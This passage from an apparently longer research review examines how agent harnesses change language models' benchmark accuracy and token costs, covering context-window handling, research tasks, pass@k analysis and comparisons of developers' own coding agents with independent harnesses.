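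That ratio depends on which models are tested. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, so the differences between them were bound to be small. Adding a fourth, weaker model that scored 30% in the minimal harness would have raised the variance between models in that harness from 1.7 to about 102 squared percentage points, with no change to the harnesses. Dan and colleagues' sample shifts the ratio in the opposite direction because it combines three competent harnesses with one model that is clearly weaker than the other two. That model produces most of the variance between models, as the other two, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, differed by less than a point on average.

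Both results can be correct because they measure different things. A university group that writes its own simple loop may score 10 points lower than it would with a well-made harness, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A group choosing between popular public harnesses is closer to the situation Dan and colleagues tested, and stands to lose fewer points if it uses a strong model.

Even so, a popular harness can work poorly with a particular model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested each of four models on Terminal-Bench 2 in four public harnesses. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved over four runs for three of them.

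| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 26.4 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek | 45.8 | 40.4 | 44.7 | 37.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 21.6 | 39.6 | 33.1 | 34.6 |

DeepAgents is the best of the four harnesses for DeepSeek and by far the worst for MiniMax-M3, whose score varies by 18 points across them. Qwen3.6's score hardly changes. When each harness's scores are averaged over these three models, the best and worst harnesses are only about 4 points apart, which understates how much the choice matters for MiniMax-M3.

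The same thing can happen on specialised tasks. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) describes a test of whether AI systems follow a bank's conduct rules. The five harnesses' average scores across four models ranged from 87.3% to 92.1%. One model scored 93.6% when the harness included a reviewer and 82.1% when the model could see the bank's policy only by searching for it. Another model's score barely changed. These results are weak evidence about coding, where the agent can usually find what it needs in the project files.

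The largest mismatch between model and harness comes from tasks that resemble research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) corrected CORE-Bench Hard and tested recent models on the resulting 39 tasks. CORE-Agent, a harness made for this benchmark, was either the best or the worst harness in the study, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 100% in CORE-Agent, 92.3% in Claude Code and 82.1% in OpenCode.

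Nadgir and colleagues read the logs to find out what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 took its answer from an image of a chart in 56% of CORE-Agent runs and 1% of Codex runs, where it usually worked from the program's output. Reading a chart was reliable if the paper's code had run cleanly. When the agent had abandoned the original code and fell back on a chart, it was right only about half the time. In CORE-Agent, the agent was also more likely to rewrite a broken program from scratch. Rewrites succeeded 68% of the time, and targeted repairs 95%. Agents may resort to rewriting on harder problems, so that comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of repairs.

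Harnesses with similar total scores can also differ in which tasks they solve. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task was solved in at least one harness. A researcher who could tell good answers from bad ones might therefore gain more by trying a second harness than by looking for the best one.

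Harness effects can also look smaller when a benchmark is too easy. If a model already solves 97% of the tasks, a better harness can add at most 3 points. Dan and colleagues separated out 51 hard tasks and found larger effects. Kimi K3 solved 45 of them in OpenCode and 41 in Pi, a gap of about 8 points, compared with 1.7 on the full set. Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi, a gap of about 22 points, compared with 7.5 on the full set.

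### What happens when the context window is tight

Some of the largest effects appear when the model runs out of space in its context window. Lewis (2026) isolated this in *Same Model, Different Harness* by comparing two settings of one harness. The main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. The tasks were 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of eight minutes per attempt.

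In the control setting, the harness kept adding commands and their results to the history. When the history filled the 20,480-token context window, the run ended, even if the model was halfway through a fix. A few long files and test logs are enough to fill a window of that size.

The treatment setting kept a full record of the run but showed the model a shorter version. Once the prompt filled half the context window, the harness cut the middle out of older results and left the four newest intact. In one run, it reduced a result from 26,684 characters to 512. The harness checked for signs of a stuck run, such as the same command failing repeatedly, and prompted the model to try something else. It also corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands.

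Lewis ran the same tasks with three sizes of window.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved in control setting | Solved in treatment setting |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 (25%) | 72 (43%) |
| 43,008 | 76 (45%) | 87 (51%) |
| 262,144 | 102 (60%) | 101 (60%) |

With the smallest window, 34 tasks were solved only in the treatment setting and 5 only in the control setting, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With the largest window, 9 were solved only in the treatment setting and 10 only in the control setting. The treatment setting's advantage had disappeared, although the 95% interval still includes differences of up to about 5 points in either direction.

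Context window size affected scores more than the harness did. Widening the window from 20,480 to 262,144 tokens let the control setting solve 59 more tasks. The treatment setting recovered 29 of those, about half, without a larger window. Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, so comparisons between sizes are less exact than comparisons between settings.

Three models besides Qwen3.6 also improved. With the smallest window and the same settings, Devstral, another open-weight model, went from 22 solved tasks to 53. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the treatment caused the gains. The control was also unusually easy to beat, because it ended the run when the history grew too long. Most current harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, shorten the history instead.

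A tight context window may explain some of the large effects in other studies, but not all. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a very small model, scored 43.1 on terminal tasks in a harness designed for small models and 25.0 in OpenHands, with a 256,000-token window in both. Dan and colleagues gave their models a million tokens, which almost completely removed this source of difference and is another reason their effects on accuracy were small.

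### Effects on accuracy and effects on cost

Two harnesses can solve the same number of tasks but use very different numbers of tokens. In Vats and Golev's experiment, pass rates never differed by more than 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Tokens per solved task are the average tokens per attempt divided by the success rate. If one harness succeeded 40% of the time and another 48%, the difference in success rate alone would make the first use only 1.2 times as many tokens per solved task. For a 40-fold difference, the first would also have to use about 33 times as many tokens per attempt. Gaps this large must therefore come mostly from how much the agent reads and writes, and an accuracy score doesn't show them.

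The differences were smaller in the study by Dan and colleagues, and they too depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, but scored 1.5 points lower in Pi. Whether the savings justify the lower score depends on how serious a failure is. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens in all three harnesses, so switching harnesses would have saved very little.

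Better results don't always cost more. In Starace's experiment, the ReAct loop made an average of 22 tool calls per harder question, and the plan-first harness made about 6. On these questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first harness was the most accurate combination (86%) and the cheapest ($0.23 per correct answer). At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the three roles cost $1.20 per correct answer, partly because some runs crashed. In HAL, by contrast, the generalist harness cost less than the specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons but was usually less accurate.

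In Lewis's experiment, the harness raised accuracy partly by letting the model work for longer. With the smallest window, the treatment setting used about 81 million prompt tokens, compared with 38 million in the control setting. It also solved many more tasks, so the number of tokens per solved task rose by only about 28%, from 0.88 to 1.12 million.

Two harnesses that use the same number of tokens could also produce quite different bills, because providers usually discount text they have recently processed, such as the earlier history of a run. Nadgir and colleagues found that some Codex runs used this discount heavily, while CORE-Agent didn't use it at all.

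On a fixed budget, a cheaper harness can produce better results. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem and the researcher can recognise a correct solution. A harness that costs a tenth as much allows ten attempts instead of one. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In practice it would be lower, because an agent tends to repeat the same mistakes. A company that can afford all ten attempts with the expensive harness gains much less from the cheap one. Efficient harnesses should therefore matter more to most outsiders than to OpenAI's researchers, who can spend far more.

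### Results on machine-learning research tasks

Few same-model comparisons use tasks that require an agent to develop a machine-learning method. MLE-bench (2024), an early benchmark of such tasks, consisted of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 20 tasks from recent research papers, such as predicting the properties of molecules and forecasting time series. The agent receives a problem, a dataset and a measure of success, but no starting code, and has 24 hours on one graphics processor.

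On their scale, 0 is the worst result any agent obtained on a task and 1 is the best published result. The scale is logarithmic in the remaining error, so halving the error on a given task always raises the score by the same amount. For example, if the worst agent had 50% accuracy and the best published result was 90%, an agent with 80% would score log(0.5/0.2) / log(0.5/0.1), or 0.57. A run without a valid submission scores 0.

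Lupidi and colleagues tested two models with three harnesses. The simplest gave the model one attempt at writing a solution. MLGym, a sequential harness, let the model repeatedly revise a single solution in a ReAct loop. AIRA-dojo used a tree search, writing several candidate programs, fixing the broken ones and developing the most promising further. The table gives the average score, with the share of valid submissions in brackets.

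| Model | One attempt | Sequential | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.057 (18%) | 0.178 (80%) | 0.309 (78%) |
| CWM, an open-weight model from Meta | 0.041 (12%) | 0.302 (91%) | 0.287 (73%) |

Both models did far better when they could try again, mostly because more of their submissions were valid. Between one attempt and the tree search, GPT-4o's score rose more than fivefold and its share of valid submissions rose more than fourfold. By a rough calculation, the average quality of its valid submissions improved by only about a quarter.

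GPT-4o scored 74% higher with the tree search than with the sequential harness, while CWM scored slightly higher with the sequential harness. MLGym and AIRA-dojo also differ in their prompts and tools, so these differences can't be attributed to the search method alone. The study's four other models, which weren't run in the sequential harness, scored between 0.179 and 0.402 with the tree search. The difference between GPT-4o's two scores was more than half the gap between the best and worst models with the tree search.

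These models are old. Current ones would probably make valid submissions much more often, which would shrink the advantage of any iterative harness over a single attempt. The effect on the gap between sequential work and tree search is harder to predict.

In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, models tried to improve a harness while running both in a shared harness and in their makers' own. Their scores differed meaningfully between the two in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task, but neither type of harness was consistently better.

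The best harness depends on the model, and this is the coding finding that generalizes most safely to research. It holds for terminal tasks, GAIA questions, reproducing papers and AIRS-Bench. A research group that picks a harness based on someone else's results with a different model could therefore choose badly. It would learn more from a small trial of two or three harnesses on its own tasks.

The small effects on accuracy are a less reliable guide because they come mainly from coding tasks that strong models nearly always solve, whereas most agents on AIRS-Bench were far from the best published results. On its five easiest tasks, tree-search agents averaged 0.67 and sequential ones 0.41, although the two groups included different models. On the five hardest, the averages were 0.03 and 0.04. Harnesses seem to make the most difference on problems that a model can solve some of the time.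 If the model can't produce a useful idea, organising its attempts better won't help much.

Research runs also last longer than most coding tests. A model that trains networks and reads logs for a whole day is more likely to fill its context window than one that fixes a bug in under an hour, so how the harness handles old results could matter more than it did for Dan and colleagues. However, all these research benchmarks supply the question and a way to check the answer, so they don't test whether a harness helps a model choose a worthwhile experiment, the task at which OpenAI's researchers found their agents weakest.

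Differences in token cost may matter less in research, because experiments also cost money. If a run uses $30 of tokens and $70 of GPU time, a harness that halves the tokens cuts the total by 15%, while one that avoids half of the experiments cuts it by at least 35%. Coding benchmarks seldom measure savings from running fewer experiments, since software tests are usually cheap to run.

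## Why does a harness help, and does it help stronger models less?

A harness raises scores without changing the model's weights, by changing what the model reads, what its outputs can do and which of its answers count. Stronger models usually gain less on tasks they can nearly manage alone, such as fixing a reported bug, but on larger tasks some of the strongest models gain the most. A secret harness could therefore put its owner ahead, but individual parts of it may lose their value within a model generation or two.

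### How a harness raises scores without changing the model

Most studies compare whole harnesses, which makes it hard to tell which part helps. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead added components one at a time to the minimal mini-swe-agent harness. They tested Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch and can run a compiled copy to see how it behaves.

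A model can use only what is in its prompt, so the most basic job of a harness is to keep the relevant text there. Trimming the rest can lower scores. When Hu and colleagues added a component that shortened old results and summarised the history, scores fell by 4.9 points for Qwen and 3.9 for DeepSeek. Lewis's harness did something similar and solved far more tasks, but in that case the model would otherwise have run out of context. Qwen's prompts on ProgramBench averaged only about 38,000 tokens, so trimming them brought little benefit and risked losing details of the program Qwen was copying. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes reducing that risk by storing the full history outside the context window, so that the harness can retrieve anything it has removed.

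Dedicated file tools also help. With only a command line, a model must write a shell command for every edit, and a misplaced quotation mark can ruin the edit. Four simple tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files raised Qwen's score by 4.6 points and DeepSeek's by 3.5.

A harness can also return errors to the model so that it can respond to a failed command in its next step. In Starace's experiment, many runs on the harder GAIA questions hit a tool error partway through. Averaged across the five models, 38% of those runs still reached the right answer with the ReAct loop, compared with 57% in the three-role harness, where one role reviews progress. The difference in tools may again explain part of the gap. The benefit also depends on how often a model makes the errors that the harness catches. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that Kimi did best in a harness that catches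 errors it is prone to make.

Some mistakes produce no error message, and models are poor at finding these in their own work. Anthropic found that Claude confidently praised its own mediocre output. Having a separate agent check the output helped, although that agent was also too lenient until an engineer revised its instructions several times.

Splitting the work among subagents helps if their roles suit the task. Hu and colleagues tested subagents that studied the original program's behaviour, compared outputs and reviewed the result. These raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points and DeepSeek's by 4.5, the largest gain from any component. Generic subagents, with roles such as "architecture design", lowered both models' scores.

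Better-organised agents also explored more sensibly. On jq, a data-processing tool, plain mini-swe-agent ran the original program 133 times, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, the agent ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On calcurse, a calendar program, the plain agent explored too little, running the original only 3 times before writing its own version. In the full harness it ran the original 45 times, and the pass rate rose from 62% to 75%.

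Finally, a harness can make several attempts and select one. If a reliable test exists, the harness can submit whichever attempt passes. Otherwise a model has to judge which attempt is best, and extra attempts help less.

Together, the components that Hu and colleagues added raised Qwen's score from 42.9 to 50.3 and DeepSeek's from 45.1 to 51.4. That is about four-fifths of the improvement Claude Code gave the same models. The components are simple and widely known, so on this kind of task a competitor could get most of the benefit of Claude Code without seeing its source code.

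### Drawing out ability or extending it

Researchers disagree about whether a harness only helps a model more reliably solve problems it could already sometimes solve, or also lets it solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Pass@1 would rise in either case, but pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts, can help distinguish between them.

Researchers usually estimate pass@k from more than *k* runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs on a problem, the estimate for that problem is

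1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* are all failures. With 2 successes in 10 runs, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Suppose a benchmark has ten problems. With a simple harness, an agent has a 20% chance of solving each one. With a tuned harness, the agent has a 60% chance on each of five problems and no chance on the other five.

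| Harness | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20% | 36% | 49% | 89% |
| Tuned | 30% | 42% | 47% | 50% |

The tuned harness is better for someone who gets one attempt, but the simple one is better for someone who can make ten attempts and recognise a correct answer.

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in real harnesses. They had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite a simple harness, then compared the best version with the original over 64 or 128 attempts per task. On LawBench, one of their benchmarks, the model has to identify which criminal charges fit the facts of a case. The simple harness showed the model a random selection of solved cases, while the best rewritten version retrieved relevant information from them.

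| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, simple | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, tuned | 44.0% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, simple | 28.0% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, tuned | 38.7% | 59% |

The tuned harness mostly improved reliability. The smaller model's pass@1 more than doubled, but over 64 attempts it solved only three more of the 100 cases than with the simple harness, gaining seven and losing four. Of the 25 points gained at pass@1, 21 came from cases it could already solve with the simple harness. The larger model's coverage fell by one case, which could easily be chance.

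The tuned harness did more clearly worse when Kim and colleagues reused it on three other sets of classification tasks. Its pass@64 was 6 to 11 points below that of the simple harness. On one set, made up of customers' questions to a bank, the tuned harness selected a prompt that allowed several labels when only one could be correct. An internal harness tuned to a company's own work might likewise perform poorly on outsiders' tasks.

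In other results, the harness looks more like it extends what the model can do. One HotpotQA question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the simple harness, the second search just repeated the question, and none of the 128 attempts found the right page. The tuned harness searched for a name that had come up in the first search, which led to the page 125 times and a correct answer 122 times. On the 63 hardest tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the model solved 52 at least once in 128 attempts with the simple harness, and 56 to 58 with the tuned versions. But the model also solved 58 with the simple harness when it reasoned for longer.

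A harness seems most likely to help a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't when the harness gives it access to new information. Even then, the harness may help little with hard problems. On HotpotQA's 41 hard questions, the model solved 29 with the simple harness and at most 30 with the tuned harnesses, while a larger model solved 32 with the simple harness.

### Can a model learn to do without its harness?

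Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, make a stronger case that harnesses extend ability. They recorded a model working in a harness, then trained a second model to reproduce those runs without one. If the harness only drew out ability the first model already had, a second model of the same size might be able to learn to reproduce the runs.

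In the most realistic test, Qwen3-1.7B alone solved about 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The harness had the model write 64 separate solutions and then combine them in groups of four until one remained, which took 85 calls and raised accuracy to 43.6%. A trained model of the same size levelled off near 36%, and adjusting more of its parameters added only about 2 points. A 4B-parameter model matched and then overtook the harness. The larger model was presumably already better at mathematics, so this doesn't prove that it had learned the harness's method.

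Gai and colleagues found the same pattern in small models trained from scratch on bracket-matching and a box-pushing puzzle. Using a larger model closed the gap, but more data and longer training did not. In an arithmetic test, a model caught up without being made larger once it had learned to write out nearly all of the 20 intermediate steps.

They also prove a version of the claim mathematically. Imagine a map of *N* places joined by one-way roads, and a model that can answer only whether a road runs from one given place to another. A harness can keep a list of the places reached so far, query the model at most *N*² times, and determine whether a route leads from the start to the destination. A model without the harness has to answer from the whole map at once. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds (NL ⊄ TC⁰), no model with a fixed number of layers can determine this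 for every map, even if it can write a chain of reasoning whose length grows with the logarithm of the input size.

In this example, the harness supplies the memory and the search method, so the system can do something the model can't do alone. The proof doesn't cover models that write long chains of reasoning, which most leading models can now do, so it provides little evidence about how much those models need a harness.

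The two studies are compatible because they use different baselines. Gai and colleagues compare a harness with no harness, while Kim and colleagues compare a tuned harness with a simpler one. Most outsiders already have a decent public harness, so Kim and colleagues' comparison is closer to their situation.

If a secret harness mainly improves reliability, a rival can make up for it with more attempts, as long as it can recognise a correct answer. On LawBench, GPT-OSS-20B needed more than eight attempts in the simple harness to cover as many cases as it solved in one attempt with the tuned harness. Such a harness would make solving problems much cheaper for its owner, but a rival could still solve the same problems. If the harness extends what the system can do, repeating attempts with a worse one won't help, and the owner would keep its advantage until the rival had a similar harness or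 a stronger model.

### Harness gains as training compute

An older measure of a harness's value is how much more training would have produced the same improvement. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called this the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with computing power *C* performs as well in a harness as a model trained with *C*′ does without one, the gain is *C*′/*C*. They estimated the gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own.

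Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, an agent harness called LATS was worth more than a tenfold increase, but it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. The harness required no training, so Davidson and colleagues warned that many more groups could improve a frontier model this way than could afford to train one.

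These estimates are from an earlier period. LATS was compared with a model that had only a few examples to follow and no agent loop, whereas current models are trained in step-by-step reasoning and tool use, and the usual comparison is between two working harnesses. A single compute figure can also hide how the result depends on the number of attempts. On LawBench, GPT-OSS-20B with the tuned harness scored 16 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B at pass@1, but the larger model was ahead from eleven attempts onwards.

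Harnesses can still make up for a large gap between models on some tasks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, and with the best one it outscored GPT-5.4 without a harness on all four benchmarks. The harnesses moved part of the reasoning into ordinary code, which worked less well on tasks that fixed steps can't capture.

Davidson and colleagues did not settle how such gains change as models grow. They noted that asking a model to think step by step typically helped larger models more, and that some techniques worked only above a certain model size. This is in tension with the now common view that better models need less help.

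### Do stronger models gain less?

On bug-fixing benchmarks, harnesses mostly do help stronger models less. Guo and colleagues collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%, though across fewer harnesses.

Hu and colleagues found a similar decline on the same benchmark's leaderboard. Compared with mini-swe-agent, OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger model has fewer failures left to fix, which explains only part of the decline. OpenHands also eliminated a smaller share of the failures, about 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

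One experiment compared OpenCode with mini-swe-agent on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For the Qwen models, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with the weakest to 2.7 with the strongest. The DeepSeek models did not follow this pattern. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, the weakest, but helped the middle models considerably. With the strongest, the two harnesses were about level, at 34.3% to 33.7%, a difference of two tasks, which is too small to mean much. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) warns that studies of this kind usually run each pairing only once or twice.

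Weak models may gain little because they can't use what the harness offers. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models improved when the harness added lessons from earlier runs, such as written instructions called skills. The table gives each model's original pass rate and its largest improvement from any of three versions of the updates, in percentage points.

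| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Gain | SkillsBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 0.0% | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 0.0% | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 5.8% | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 24.4% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 25.6% | 5.8 |

On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its runs and followed it in 14% of those, while Opus 4.6 loaded one in 96% and followed it in 76%. Qwen3-235B gained the most on SWE-bench Verified, but Haiku 4.5 gained the most on SkillsBench, which is much harder. So the model that gains most from a harness can change with task difficulty.

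The trend can reverse on larger tasks. Hu and colleagues found that only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent on ProgramBench. OpenCode gave Qwen3.7-Max an advantage of 8.8 points on ProgramBench, more than three times the advantage it gave on SWE-bench Pro. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the advantage was 7.3 points on ProgramBench and 0.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Developers may also have trained their models specifically on bug-fixing tasks, which would reduce the need for a harness only on those tasks.

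Starace predicted, before collecting data, that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. On the easier GAIA questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank with model strength, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. If the crashed runs count as wrong answers, however, Opus's gap on the harder questions is 14 points, smaller than Haiku's 20. The evidence that the strongest Claude model gained most is therefore weak, though there is better evidence that it remained sensitive to the harness.

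Both experiments also ran their models without extended reasoning. Longer reasoning can replace some of what a harness provides, so the experiments may overstate how much frontier models depend on a harness in normal use. However, in the study by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4's scores with Codex and CORE-Agent differed by 44 points, which shows that a poorly matched harness can still lower a model's score substantially. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a survey of 66 pairings of frontier models and harnesses in which the models' ranking changed with the harness.

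Whether a harness matters less for stronger models can depend on how a benchmark defines success. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. When a score of 0.8 out of 1 counted as success, stronger models' results tended to vary less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73 between model strength and variation). When only full marks counted, the relationship disappeared (+0.16). Strong models may be able to do most of a task in any harness but still need a good one to complete it.

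Some harnesses work only with a strong model. *Harness-Zero* (2026) tested a design in which a second copy of the model reviews each step and can replace it. This design scored 1 point higher than a harness made of ordinary code with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 12 points lower with the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Qwen reviewer replaced two-thirds of the steps it looked at and did more harm than good. A company with a stronger unreleased model might therefore benefit from a harness that would be useless to outsiders, at least until public models caught up.

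### How Anthropic simplified a harness as its models improved

In March 2026, Anthropic described how one of its engineers had built a harness for long application projects, then removed parts of it as new models arrived. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator wrote the application, and an evaluator clicked through the result and reported faults. When the engineer asked for a tool for making retro video games, Claude Opus 4.5 alone built a tool whose games didn't respond to the controls. With the harness, it built a tool with a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost.

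An earlier harness relied on context resets, in which a new agent with an empty context window takes over from a written handover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed them because it tended to finish prematurely as its context window filled up, even with compaction. Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, so the engineer dropped the resets, which Anthropic says had become "dead weight".

With Opus 4.5, the generator still worked on one feature at a time, and the evaluator graded each feature before the next began. After the release of Opus 4.6, the engineer removed this structure and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The new model worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The engineer kept the planner because the generator attempted too little without it. The evaluator still found serious gaps, such as a record button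 that didn't record, but it was an unnecessary expense on tasks that the model could now do reliably by itself.

This is a case study rather than a controlled experiment. The engineer compared only a few runs, judged the results personally, and changed the harness and the model at about the same time. The engineer first tried to simplify the harness by removing many parts at once, but the result did not match the original's performance. Still, the account fits the benchmark results. A component helps most on tasks just beyond what the model can do alone, and each new model moves that boundary. The engineer concluded that the range of useful harnesses "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. Anthropic has also found that fixed workflows made its research agents do worse.

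One major part of the harness became unnecessary within about three months, between the releases of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A rival that spent those months copying that part would have gained little. But a company that can test its next model before release can work out early which parts to drop and what to add, and so start each generation ahead.

Some of what a harness provides will probably remain useful through several generations of models. NeuronFeed quotes Weng's argument that even if models absorb many harness improvements, "the need to specify goals and context will not disappear". A better model would still need information about which experiments a company has already tried and what the company would count as a useful result. Much of this lasting advantage would come from the company's own records and priorities, which a copy of the software wouldn't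 include.

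## Do developers' own coding agents get more from their models than independent harnesses?

Developers' own coding agents sometimes get more from their models than independent harnesses do, but not by a consistent margin. The most careful tests on programming tasks find no clear average difference, though most of these tests are too small to rule out a lead of several percentage points for the developers' agents. In several other tests, Claude Code has beaten the typical independent harness, while Codex's results are more mixed. The largest gaps come from particular combinations of model, harness and task, including one on an AI research task.

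### The case for a native advantage

A company that makes both a model and a harness can train the model to use the harness. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. If those attempts run through Claude Code, the model gets practice with Claude Code's tools, edit format and summaries of earlier work. Engineers can then adapt the harness to how the new model behaves and train again.

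Gundlach and colleagues argue that a model and harness could improve together in this way, giving the developer an advantage that outsiders can't easily copy. An outside programmer can adapt a harness to Claude but can't retrain Claude to suit the harness, and training a comparable model from scratch would cost far too much. As new Claude models became more specialised, independent harnesses might even get worse results from them. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the Princeton team behind HAL, similarly credits model developers with a "systematic advantage in building better scaffolds".

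Gundlach and colleagues admit that their data don't establish that Anthropic already benefits from joint training. Claude Code did exceptionally well in those data, but HAL's page for it lists results on only one benchmark, and only with Claude models. Those results don't show whether the harness suits Claude in particular or is simply good.

Experiments on other models show that training can adapt a model to a particular harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites work by Thangarajah and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. The base models' scores varied far less. *Finding the Right Fit* cites Polar, a system for running reinforcement learning through unmodified harnesses. With Polar, one model gained 22.6 points from training in Codex but only 0.6 from training in Qwen Code, the harness made by the model's developer.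 The model may have gained less in Qwen Code because it was already well adapted to it.

These experiments don't show how much Claude or GPT models depend on their makers' harnesses. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models for use in other companies' products, so they have a commercial reason to train them to work in many harnesses. Polar's results also suggest that outsiders can adapt a model to a harness if they have its weights, but only the developer can do this with a closed model.

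### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures most time horizons with two of its own harnesses, a simple ReAct loop and a more elaborate one called Triframe. Some readers suspected that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, which would mean METR was underestimating them. In February 2026, a METR researcher compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe.

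Before each action, Triframe has one subagent advise on strategy, several others propose actions, and a further group rate the proposals. It then executes the highest-rated one. METR hadn't specifically optimised either of its harnesses for Claude or GPT models. In each comparison, both harnesses had the same token budget, which was 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. The researcher also added messages to Claude Code and Codex showing the model how many tokens it had left.

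To measure uncertainty, METR used a *bootstrap*, which redraws the test data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of these samples, so the data give almost no reason to prefer either harness for Opus 4.5. Codex had the longer horizon in 14.5% of samples, and Triframe in about 85%. This favours Triframe, but a conventional significance test would require one harness to lead in about 97.5% of samples. These percentages measure confidence about which harness is better, and a small difference can produce the same percentage as a larger but noisier one.

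Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct, since its score was still rising as it approached the token limit. The researcher therefore reran Claude Code with 32 million tokens, four times the original limit. In preliminary results, its score barely changed, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain why Claude Code had no advantage over ReAct.

A more serious limitation is that METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI specialised for its coding agent. Any benefit of joint training should be largest in that version. The researcher thought GPT-5-Codex might do much better in Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A smaller increase could still be large, since a 50% gain would turn a two-hour horizon into a three-hour one.

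Other details also put the native harnesses at a disadvantage. METR's software for running them was still rough, and the researcher thought that small changes, such as prompts not to give up early, could moderately improve their results. Preliminary measurements had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each native harness was compared with whichever of METR's two harnesses seemed stronger for that model. Still, METR had seen no major improvement from native harnesses in earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last of which was made for Codex.

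### "Harness or Model?" and the limits of 80 tasks

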